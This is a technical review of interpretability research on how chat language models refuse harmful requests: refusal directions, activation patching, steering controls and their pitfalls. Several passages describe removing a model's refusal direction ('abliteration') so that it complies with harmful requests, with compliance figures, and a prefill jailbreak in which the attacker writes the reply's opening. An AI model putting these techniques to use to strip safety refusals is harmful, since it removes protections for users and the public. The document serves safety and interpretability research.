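Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and each formatting token after the instruction, they averaged the hidden states separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other to get a candidate direction. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may encode only an opening word such as "I". The remaining candidates had to induce refusal when added and barely affect harmless prompts when removed. From those that met both conditions, the researchers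 kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal on another 32 harmful instructions.

The researchers compared candidate directions by the log-odds that the reply would begin with a refusing word, so a value above zero means that such a word is more likely than not. They had selected prompts so that every harmful one started above zero and every harmless one below. Removing the chosen direction lowered the average for harmful prompts to between −4.2 and −14.4, depending on the model. A value of −4.2 corresponds to a probability of 1.4%. Adding the direction raised the average for harmless prompts above zero in all 13 models, although only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B. Because the researchers had chosen the directions using these prompts, they also generated full replies to 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless requests, and they found both effects again.

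The edit changed refusal without much damage to the models' other abilities. Performance on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics dropped by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where every model did worse.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their evidence comes from much broader edits than the one at the bracket. They removed the direction at every layer and position, and they added it at one layer but at every position. These experiments show that refusal in these models depends on the direction somewhere, but they don't show that it depends on any single state. The researchers also make no claim about what the direction represents, which could be "harm", "danger", or nothing with a simple meaning.

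Results from Llama-2 7B suggest that an explicit instruction can restore much of the model's tendency to refuse after the refusal direction is removed. Llama-2's default system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, tells the model to avoid harmful content. With the direction removed, the model complied with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one. The prompt's wording doesn't fully explain this difference, because the same text lowered Qwen 7B's compliance rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

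### More than one direction

A model may have more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They started with a random direction and adjusted it in small steps until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left harmless replies unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

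The researchers extended the search to several perpendicular directions at once, requiring that any mixture of them in positive proportions also control refusal. Such mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions within a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

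A cone could still be one mechanism that many directions affect. Removing one of two perpendicular directions from a state leaves that state's value along the other unchanged. But later layers compute new contributions from the edited state, and these can alter the value along the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues tested a direction perpendicular to the difference between averages and found that removing either of the two weakened the other in later layers.

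They therefore adopted a stricter definition based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Two directions count as independent only if removing one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the hidden states unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this definition, although each new one had a weaker effect on refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect kept growing as more of them were removed together, and removing four or more had a stronger effect than removing the direction from the averages. This would be hard to explain if they all acted on one mechanism.

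This kind of search can find directions that a model never uses. The researchers checked one of theirs and found that changing the input text alone could weaken it, so the model's ordinary processing can at least affect it. They also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated by steering along the original direction. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of refusal.

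The refusal direction does seem to depend on the kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond a model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. On a test set where Gemma 2 9B normally refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones, each direction made it refuse at least 92% of both.

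Removal was much more selective. In the same model, removing the direction for a single category stopped at most 14% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts, while removing one direction computed from all 11 categories stopped 81%. For Llama-3 8B, the figures were at most 39% for a single category and 70% for the combined direction. This resembles the result with the six heads. Many different interventions can make a model refuse, but stopping refusals requires changing whatever the different refusals have in common.

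How much of the effect a single direction preserves also depends on the model. Lee and colleagues inserted an intact model's states into a damaged one, and also tried inserting only the strongest direction of the difference between the two models' states. This preserved at most 39% of the effect in their Llama and Yi models but at least 89% in OLMo-2-13B.

### Replacing states in both directions

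If refusal worked like a switch, an edit that turns it off at one position should have a counterpart that turns it on at the same position. Liu and colleagues designed their paired prompts to test this. One prompt in each pair ends with an instruction to answer with exactly A or B. The other has an instruction to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output exactly "REFUSE". Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the study, follows both instructions.

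In the first test, a linear probe could read the correct answer perfectly from the hidden states of the run in which the model withheld it.

To test whether the model could be made to use that information, the researchers copied the last position's state from the answering run into the withholding run. They first compared the logits of the two letters. Without a replacement, the withholding run favoured the correct letter 50% of the time, which is chance. After a replacement at any layer from 16 to 26, it always did. In full replies, a replacement at layer 22 or 26 always made the model begin with the correct letter, but half of these replies also contained a refusing phrase. To remove those phrases, the researchers had to replace the states at the last three positions. So even in the successful direction, replacing the last position alone did not fully remove refusal, although it scored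 1.00 on the logit comparison.

For the reverse test, they copied the withholding run's last state into the answering run. The model now favoured the correct letter 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues treat the gap between 1.00 and 0.50 as a sign that releasing an answer is easier than suppressing it. On its own, this is weak evidence. An untouched withholding run also scores 0.50, so by the recovery formula the replacement closed the whole gap:

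recovery = (0.50 − 1.00) / (0.50 − 1.00) = 1

The failure is much clearer in the full replies. The table shows the shares of replies that contained the correct answer and that contained an explicit refusal after the researchers copied withholding states into the answering run.

| Positions replaced | Layer 16: answered | Layer 16: refused | Layer 22: answered | Layer 22: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
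| Last one | 50% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% | 0% | 17% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the hidden state at the last position in layer 26 stopped the model from giving any correct answers, but it still never refused. These results support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that suppressing an answer and composing a refusal are separate steps.

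The 84% figure is a peak that depends on the layer and the number of positions replaced. Replacing the same three positions six layers later produced refusals only 17% of the time. Adding a fourth position at layer 16 eliminated the effect, which the researchers attribute to some kind of interference but can't explain. The last three positions contain only formatting that introduces the assistant's reply, so whatever their states contribute to refusal must have arrived through attention. The researchers also tried replacing single attention heads, only the attention outputs, or only the MLP outputs at layer 16. None of these switched the model between refusing and answering.

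### Did the replacement release the answer or copy it?

As with any late replacement, inserting the answering run's final state might just copy the letter the model was about to give in that run. The experiment would then provide no evidence about the answer hidden in the withholding run.

A further test makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues averaged the difference between withholding and answering states over 256 pairs. One shared direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the difference's squared length at the three layers they analysed. Removing this direction from withholding runs could eliminate refusals and bring back the correct answer every time in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 4 models. In Mistral-7B, it brought back half of the answers. Because an average over many questions can't supply the answer to a particular one, the withheld answer must have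 been available to later layers in these models.

Adding the direction and removing it did not have symmetric effects. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, adding half of the average difference was enough to stop the model from answering. Explicit refusals reached 84% only when the researchers added twice the average difference, well beyond the normal gap between the two kinds of run. The 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 had a similarly dominant direction, but neither adding nor removing it at the layers tested changed the replies.

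### Is the asymmetry specific to refusal?

Conflicting instructions don't produce the asymmetry by themselves. As a control, Liu and colleagues used an instruction to give the wrong option instead of the instruction to withhold. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing a single state at the last position could either restore the correct answer or impose the wrong one, with a 100% success rate in both directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 83% for restoring the correct answer and 100% for imposing the wrong one.

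The control is less demanding than it looks because a wrong letter is easier to impose than a refusal. A letter takes one token and fits the format set by the answering prompt. "REFUSE" breaks that format and probably takes more than one token, while the state at the last position most directly determines the first. In a version with whole sentences, one inserted state again imposed the wrong answer every time. But the sentences in both runs began with A or B, so the replacement mainly had to change a letter.

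They also tested instructions to output a word outside the two options, such as "PASS" or "SKIP". Replacing one state made the model give the correct answer every time. For these words, they don't report the reverse test, in which a replacement would have to make an answering run output "PASS". That test would be a closer comparison, because it would show whether the difficulty lies in refusal or in leaving the A/B format.

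There is independent evidence that the question format affects refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous knowledge, with and without answer options. Both models refused some open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for open questions that it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with a refusal direction. With options added, the similarity for the same questions was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. The instruction to reply with a letter was the decisive part of the format.

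Epifantsev and colleagues then ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability that the model's first word began a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. The rise is small, but it suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The answering prompts in Liu's experiment also tell the model to choose a letter, and that instruction may counteract a refusing state inserted at one position.

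### Results on other models

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on six more models, replacing only the state at the last position. The table shows the best result at any layer they tried.

| Model | Release: correct letter favoured | Release: answer given in full reply | Reverse: explicit refusal in full reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
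| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Five of the seven models behaved asymmetrically. In the two larger Qwen models, a single replacement did not change the written replies in either direction, so the asymmetry appeared only in the preference between letters. The lack of effect on replies may be due more to the choice of layers than to the models. The researchers tested replies at layers 16, 22 and 26, and even layer 26 is only a little over halfway through the 14-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they saw an effect on the letter preference only when they moved to layers 40 to 58. Replacing the state after the last layer would certainly change the first word, so replacement must start to work at some depth.

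### Requests the model was trained to refuse

The A/B task tests obedience to an instruction rather than safety training, and the Llama-2 results with and without a system prompt were weak evidence that the two can differ. Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B with natural harmful prompts.

They started with 108 candidate pairs of requests for speeches, online threads and blog posts, and kept the 66 in which the model reliably refused one request and carried out the other. They excluded emails and articles because refusals were unstable for those formats. This selection makes the comparison cleaner, but the rates below don't estimate how often a replacement would work on harmful requests in general.

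| Layer | Refusing run carried out the task after receiving answering states | Answering run refused after receiving refusing states |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64% | 45% |
| 22 | 62% | 2% |
| 26 | 59% | 0% |

A larger set of 283 pairs gave almost the same results. After the replacement, between 66% and 70% of refusing runs carried out the task. In the other direction, the refusal rate fell from 51% at layer 16 to 2% and then 1%. The set contained 253 pairs of speeches and 30 of threads, and the threads showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

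These results support the asymmetry at layers 22 and 26. It is much weaker at layer 16, where inserting refusing states caused a refusal in about half of the pairs. So for harmful requests, refusal is hard to insert mainly at the later layers.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

Arditi and Obeso caused a refusal by intervening at one position, but resetting six heads didn't remove it. Liu and colleagues got a model to answer instead of refusing by intervening at one position, but couldn't cause a refusal there. The two studies used different models, but they also intervened at different places and gave the models different tasks.

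Depth probably explains much of the difference in how often the replacements caused refusals. The bracket in Llama-2 comes before the end of the prompt, and the researchers replaced its state at layer 9 of 32. The inserted state could therefore affect the remaining formatting tokens and every token of the reply through more than 20 further layers. Liu and colleagues replaced the state at the final position at layers 16 to 26 of a 28-layer model, so no later prompt tokens could carry the change and fewer layers remained to turn it into a refusal. The test on natural prompts also supports this explanation, since moving the replacement from layer 16 to layer 22 cut refusals from 45% to 2% with the same model and requests.

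The tasks also differed. The request for a pie recipe contained no instruction against refusing, and safety training had already taught Llama-2 to respond to signs of harm with a full refusal, so the inserted state may only have had to supply such a sign. In the A/B task, the target prompt contained an instruction to answer with a letter, and only the source prompt contained the instruction to output "REFUSE". A single inserted state would have had to convey the "REFUSE" instruction and outweigh the instruction to answer with a letter, which was still present in the other positions.

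Differences in how refusal was measured explain less. Arditi and Obeso based their map on only the first word of the reply, but the reply about pie was a complete refusal, so the 2023 effect extended beyond that word.

The two studies used interventions of very different sizes to try to remove refusals. Arditi and Obeso reset six heads, which changes a small part of the computation and leaves the harmful request in place for other heads and later layers to process. Liu and colleagues overwrote the entire final state late in the network, so nothing from the withholding run remained at that position. If Arditi and Obeso had inserted the whole final state from a harmless run at a similar depth, the first word would very likely have changed as well.

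Even replacing the whole final state doesn't always remove a refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tested seven statements that a model refused, copying in states from the corresponding questions. Replacing the state at only the final position removed the refusal in four cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. Replacing the states of all 22 tokens from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed it in all seven cases at every layer tested. Replacing the state at the punctuation mark alone had no effect in any case.

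That last result seems to conflict with the one from Llama-2, where replacing the state at a single token just after the request was enough to change the reply. Depth is again a plausible reason. By layer 51, later positions have probably already received the relevant information from the punctuation mark, so changing its state comes too late. Seven cases are too few to settle this. A better test would take one model and one set of harmful and harmless requests, replace the states at the same positions in both directions at every layer, and count refusals in the full replies.

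## When does a replacement give a misleading answer?

A replacement can change a model's behaviour just as a researcher predicted, but for a different reason. Alex Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* gives an example from experiments on a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests when asked normally, but only 3% of them when the reply began with the attacker's opening.

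Replacing the state at the start of such a reply with an average state from harmful prompts made the model refuse again. On its own, this result suggests that the attack hid the request's harmfulness and the inserted state restored it.

But an average state from harmless prompts worked equally well. With either state, Kwon measured refusal rates of 97% at layer 8 and 100% at layers 10, 12 and 14. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, either state restored refusal to 100% at every layer tested. Kwon's explanation is that a state from the end of any prompt disrupts the continuation of the attacker's opening, and the model falls back on refusing. The harmful request was still in the prompt, and the model had always refused it without that opening.

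### What survived the controls

A smaller edit did have an effect specific to harm. Kwon trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then added the probe's direction to the states of the attacked reply. At layer 12, this restored refusal in 48% of cases. Random directions of the same length, all perpendicular to the harm direction, restored it in 14% on average, a difference of 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). At layer 8, the rates were 33% for the harm direction and 16% for the random ones.

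The prompts in this test overlapped with those used to choose the layers, so Kwon computed a new harm direction from 200 other requests and tested it on 100 requests not used to compute it. The new direction restored 42%, compared with 13% for random directions, so most of the effect carried over to new prompts.

Kwon tried 24 random directions, and their results ranged from 0% to 60%. At layer 8, four of the 24 restored more refusal than the harm direction did. An experimenter who tried only one random direction could have concluded that the harm direction was uniquely effective or that it was useless, depending on which random direction they picked.

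A different edit had a larger effect. Kwon averaged the model's states over the early part of its reply, first when it was refusing normally and then under attack. Subtracting the attacked average from the refusing one and adding the result to the same part of new attacked replies restored refusal in 74% of cases. A random vector of the same length restored none. Kwon computed the difference from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. In Phi-3-mini, the difference restored refusal in 69% of cases and the random vector in 2%. Kwon calls this transplanting the model's refusing state, but it is steering with an average difference, because the edit adds to the attacked run's state without replacing it. The results show that moving the attacked state towards the refusing state can restore refusal, and that the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

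A control can also mislead if it changes two things at once. Kwon added the harm direction to different stretches of the reply to find out which part mattered. In an early version of this test, the stretch labelled as the whole reply included the attacker's opening words but the two halves did not, so the comparison mixed up the position of the edit with whether it covered the opening. In the corrected version, editing the first half restored 42%, about the same as editing everything (41%), while editing the second half restored only 6% at double strength.

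Kwon also blocked the early reply's attention to the attacker's opening. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, but was only 1% when an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked. Kwon then ran the same test on the base version of the model, which had no safety training and so no safety mechanism to suppress. Blocking attention to the opening cut the share of harmful replies from 64% to 25%, and the matched control left it at 64%. The rise in refusal therefore doesn't show that the opening had been suppressing a safety mechanism. The opening seems to work mostly through the ordinary way a language model continues a text, and safety training affects what the model does once that influence is gone.

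### States the model would not produce by itself

In the first of these experiments, Kwon took an average state from the end of a prompt and inserted it at the start of a reply, where the model would probably never have such a state. Grant and colleagues examine this problem in general, and their simplest example uses only two numbers per state.

Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two states on its edge, a source at c + (r, 0) and a target at c + (0, r). An experimenter copies the first number from the source and keeps the second number from the target. The new state is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

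√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r

Both original states were natural, but the mixture lies 41% further from the centre than any natural state can. Grant and colleagues prove that some pair of states will cause this problem for almost any shape of natural region. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Replacing a whole hidden state avoids mixing numbers within that state, but the new state may still be inconsistent with the unchanged states at other positions.

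Grant and colleagues found the same effect in trained language models when they tested three methods: adding an average difference, replacing along learned directions, and rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each state into many simpler features. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods' findings wrong.

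Some departures from the model's usual states are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state h by a weight matrix W, and Wv = 0 for some vector v, then W(h + v) = Wh, even if the model has never processed a state like h + v. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final answer could still invalidate a claim about what an individual neuron between the edit and the answer was doing.

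Other departures make the network compute its answer in a way it never normally does. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that reads a state of four numbers and sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network adds up the three outputs and chooses A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). An experimenter adds this difference to the B states to see whether it turns them into A.

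| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classes both B states as A, so the experiment appears to have succeeded. But the first is classed as A entirely because of unit 3, which outputs zero for every natural state. The experimenter would have found a way to control the network without learning how it recognises A. Averaging can also mislead, because all three units output zero for the average A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so the network would not class it as A.

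An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, a separate context value can push the decision to a third class, C. In natural states, that value must be at least 1 to do so, but after the edit 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only contexts with values below 0.75 would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues also tried to keep edited states close to natural ones while learning which directions to replace. In a synthetic task, this cut the measured departure from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and directions learned with smaller departures tended to work better on a different set of classes. They caution that a smaller departure reduces the risk of activating an unused pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

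*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software that measures how far a patched state lies from a set of natural ones, adjusting for how much natural states vary in each direction. The software labels a distant state's departure harmless if the state has little effect on the output and suspect if it has a large effect. A genuine finding also has a large effect, so a suspect label is best read as a reason to run more tests.

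### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to show how replacement along a direction can work through a part of the state that normally has no effect. The network outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Neuron 3 carries the number to the output. Neuron 1 also holds the number, but it doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning its value is 0 for every input.

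Now we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. The source state is (5, 0, 5) and the target state is (1, 0, 1). We patch each neuron separately, and also patch along the direction d = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines neurons 1 and 2. The source and target differ along d by (5 − 1)/√2, so the replacement adds ((5 − 1)/√2)d = (2, 2, 0) to the target state.

| What is patched | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
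|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction d | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along d changes the output as much as patching neuron 3 does, even though neuron 3 stays at 1. Neuron 1 differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to neuron 2, which affects the output. Patching either neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone has no effect.

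Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction step by step until replacing along it gives the desired answer. They measured success as the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 0% a patch has no effect, and above 100% it makes the model prefer the wrong name on average.

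Replacing all the neurons in the MLP at layer 8 had an effect of −8%, meaning it slightly strengthened the right answer. Replacing along a single learned direction in the same MLP had an effect of 46.7%. The researchers then removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, which has no effect on the model by itself. Removing it should have made little difference if the model really used the direction, but the effect fell to 13.5%.

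Such directions are easy to find because many changes to an MLP's neurons don't affect its output. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions never reach the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the problem. A direction learned there gave 140.7%, and still gave 127.5% after they removed the part that the components reading the stream could not use.

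### A dispute about the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such results as genuine facts about how a network represents information.

One argument against the test for an illusion is that it also rejects a faithful answer. The example is neuron 3 in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of neuron 3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Replacing the hidden state along only this part, with a source input of 5 and a target input of 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output makes only 20% of the full change from 1 to 5, so the test would classify neuron 3 as an illusion too.

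The 20% figure depends on leaving the readable part at its shortened length. The usual formula for replacement along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the readable part to that length gives an output of 5 and preserves the whole effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. In the toy network, the readable part of the misleading direction d points the same way as neuron 3's readable part, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. With or without rescaling, the test therefore fails to show that neuron 3 is faithful and d is not.

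Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the evidence from real models. The direction learned in GPT-2's MLP made the model switch to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything, since the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained that way could just learn to produce one answer.

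The two groups agree on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found almost nothing in the MLP (4%) and a strong result in the residual stream (70%). They disagree largely about what a successful patch is evidence for. The MLP result is a real discovery about what a direction can make a network do. But most work on refusal aims to find which states normally drive the decision, and for that purpose the result is misleading, because replacing the whole MLP didn't push the model towards the wrong name at all.

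### When a part has more effect than the whole

In that experiment, replacing one direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole hidden state, which includes that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen and shows that it is common.

Suppose replacing the whole state changes it by Δ = (1, 0), so the two inputs differ only in the first number. Suppose also that the output rises by 1 for each unit of either number, which the vector w = (1, 1) expresses. Replacing the whole state changes the output by w·Δ = 1. Replacing along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

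(d·Δ) × (w·d)

For d = (1, 0), the effect is 1, the same as replacing the whole state. For d = (0.924, 0.383), which lies halfway between Δ and w, it is 0.924 × 1.307 ≈ 1.207. This edit moves the second number by 0.354, even though both inputs have the same second number. Replacing along the perpendicular direction moves it back by the same amount and has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1. The effect along d is larger because the edit leaves out the perpendicular part that would have cancelled this movement, not because d isolates the relevant information better.

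For small changes, the effect of replacing a whole hidden state is the sum of the effects of replacing its parts, in any number of dimensions. Replacing one part has a larger effect than replacing the whole exactly when the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favor such parts.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using tasks such as grammar, sentiment and factual recall. They started with the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state must reproduce the source run's answer exactly. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, replacing the state along some direction could have a clearly larger effect than replacing all of it. DAS with its usual objective found such a direction in 1,096 of these combinations, and the typical effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of replacing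 the whole state, depending on the model.

They then started from the same initial directions but trained them to match the whole effect instead of maximising the answer. The learned directions typically produced an effect within about 3% of the whole effect. Since only the objective had changed, most of the earlier excess came from the objective, not the network.

In six smaller models, replacing only the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 cells compared. In one example, with a film review, replacing the whole state at a verb moved the answer by 9% of the difference between the two inputs, while replacing the learned direction moved it by 86%. At 4,300 cells, replacing the learned direction had a significant positive effect, but replacing the whole state did not, even together with the most helpful neighbouring region.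 Most of these effects were small, but a researcher who used only DAS would have counted all 4,300 cells as places where the model handles the task.

Testing on new prompts can reveal a direction that fits only its training examples, but not one that pushes every example too far in the same way. When the researchers tested directions on unseen sentence templates for the task with two names, the directions still pushed too far in all 13 models with valid results. On held-out prompts about facts, they did so in 223 of 224 cases.

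Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state replacement next to every learned effect. They did not test refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues also found their refusal directions by training on the model's behaviour, so the same comparison would help show how much of those directions' effect reflects ordinary processing. The whole state at one position is also an imperfect reference. In Pythia-410m, replacing the states at two words moved the answer by about 120% of the difference between the inputs, because the run then combined states from two different sentences.

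### When removing a state changes nothing

False negatives are just as much of a problem. Resetting six attention heads in Llama-2 left refusal intact, even though those heads could cause it. Similarly, Kwon ablated each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and none of the ablations reduced refusal. The ablations did change the model's logits, so the code was working. Removing all the heads in a single layer usually left refusal at 100% too.

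Replacing a component's hidden state may leave the model's decision unchanged even if that component normally contributes to it. Two likely explanations are redundancy, where any one of several components is enough, and self-repair, where backup components take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

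Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct next token's logit with the drop in that logit when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

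Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing logits, a model rescales its final state to a standard size. Removing a head's output tends to make the state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the same answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair.

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) questioned whether anything is being repaired. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They tested four models on judging statements true or false, and one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and measured how much other parts of the model contributed at each step.

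In 68 of 81 cases, the contribution of the apparent backup followed close to a straight line as the main signal changed, whereas a backup that switched on only when the signal failed would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which pushed against the main neurons more strongly as the signal grew. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so the answer falls by 2 instead of 3. The counterweight has only stopped opposing the neuron, but the smaller drop looks like a repair. In this example, the drop of 2 is the neuron's true net effect, and 3 is its direct contribution.

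Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, much less than the earlier estimate. The two studies removed different components and used very different texts, so both figures could be right. Neither study looked at refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested the removal of refusal directions from recent models and points out that a model with stronger self-repair would keep more of its refusals after the same edit. The paper did not measure self-repair in those models, so how much self-repair protects refusal is still unknown.

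Redundancy also makes the effect of replacing a component hard to predict from what that component writes. Nadaf compared the two in a pair of reward models, which score replies so that developers can train chat models on the scores. Ranking components by their direct contribution to the score poorly predicted how much patching them would matter, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03 (1 would mean perfect agreement). Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways are a likely reason.

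A null result is more informative when the replacement leaves less of the original run in place. Ablating one head leaves almost all of it. Replacing the states at every position of a layer with those from a prompt of equal length leaves later layers nothing from which to recover the original answer, and the output must match the source run. Most experiments fall between these extremes, so a failed replacement at one position mainly shows that the position wasn't necessary at that depth.

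### The controls a sound experiment needs

The easiest control to run is a self-copy, which writes a run's own state back into the same place. If the output changes at all, the code is faulty. This check would probably have caught the layer-numbering error in StableLM-2, since writing a nearly final state into an early layer would have changed the output even without any other intervention. It is also useful to check that a real intervention has some effect. Kwon confirmed that the head ablations changed the logits before interpreting their lack of effect on refusal.

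To test whether the content of an inserted state matters, researchers should compare it with a state from the same layer and the same kind of position, but from a prompt without the property under study. Kwon used an average harmless state for this comparison, and it overturned the study's most impressive result. A comparison with random noise alone might not have revealed the problem, because noise lacks whatever the states at the end of a prompt have in common.

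For edits along a direction, the usual control is a random direction with the same length and strength. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses such controls when it restores a safety-trained model's refusal direction in models that have lost their refusals. One random direction is not enough, as the range from 0% to 60% in Kwon's experiment shows. Beating the average of many is still a fairly easy test, because most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little to do with anything the model represents. A direction for topic or tone might also beat them. A direction computed from another contrast between real prompts is a harder test of whether the effect is specific to harm.

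Researchers also need to test on held-out prompts, which they haven't used to compute the direction or to choose the layer and strength. Trying many settings and reporting the best one exaggerates the effect, even when the direction is sound. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) tested many layers with directions built from the same requests, so it describes its results as identifying candidate layers, not as independent validation. Directions trained to change the output can exaggerate the effect even on held-out prompts, so researchers also need to compare them with whole-state replacement.

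Finally, the experiment has to score full replies, because a first-word score or a search for refusal phrases can miss some of the ways a patched model fails. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a comparison with human judgements in which phrase matching scored 0.37 on Cohen's kappa and language models fine-tuned as judges scored about 0.81. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On unmodified models, phrase matching came within 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points of a GPT-4 judge, so much of its error may arise only after the model is altered, as it is in every replacement experiment.

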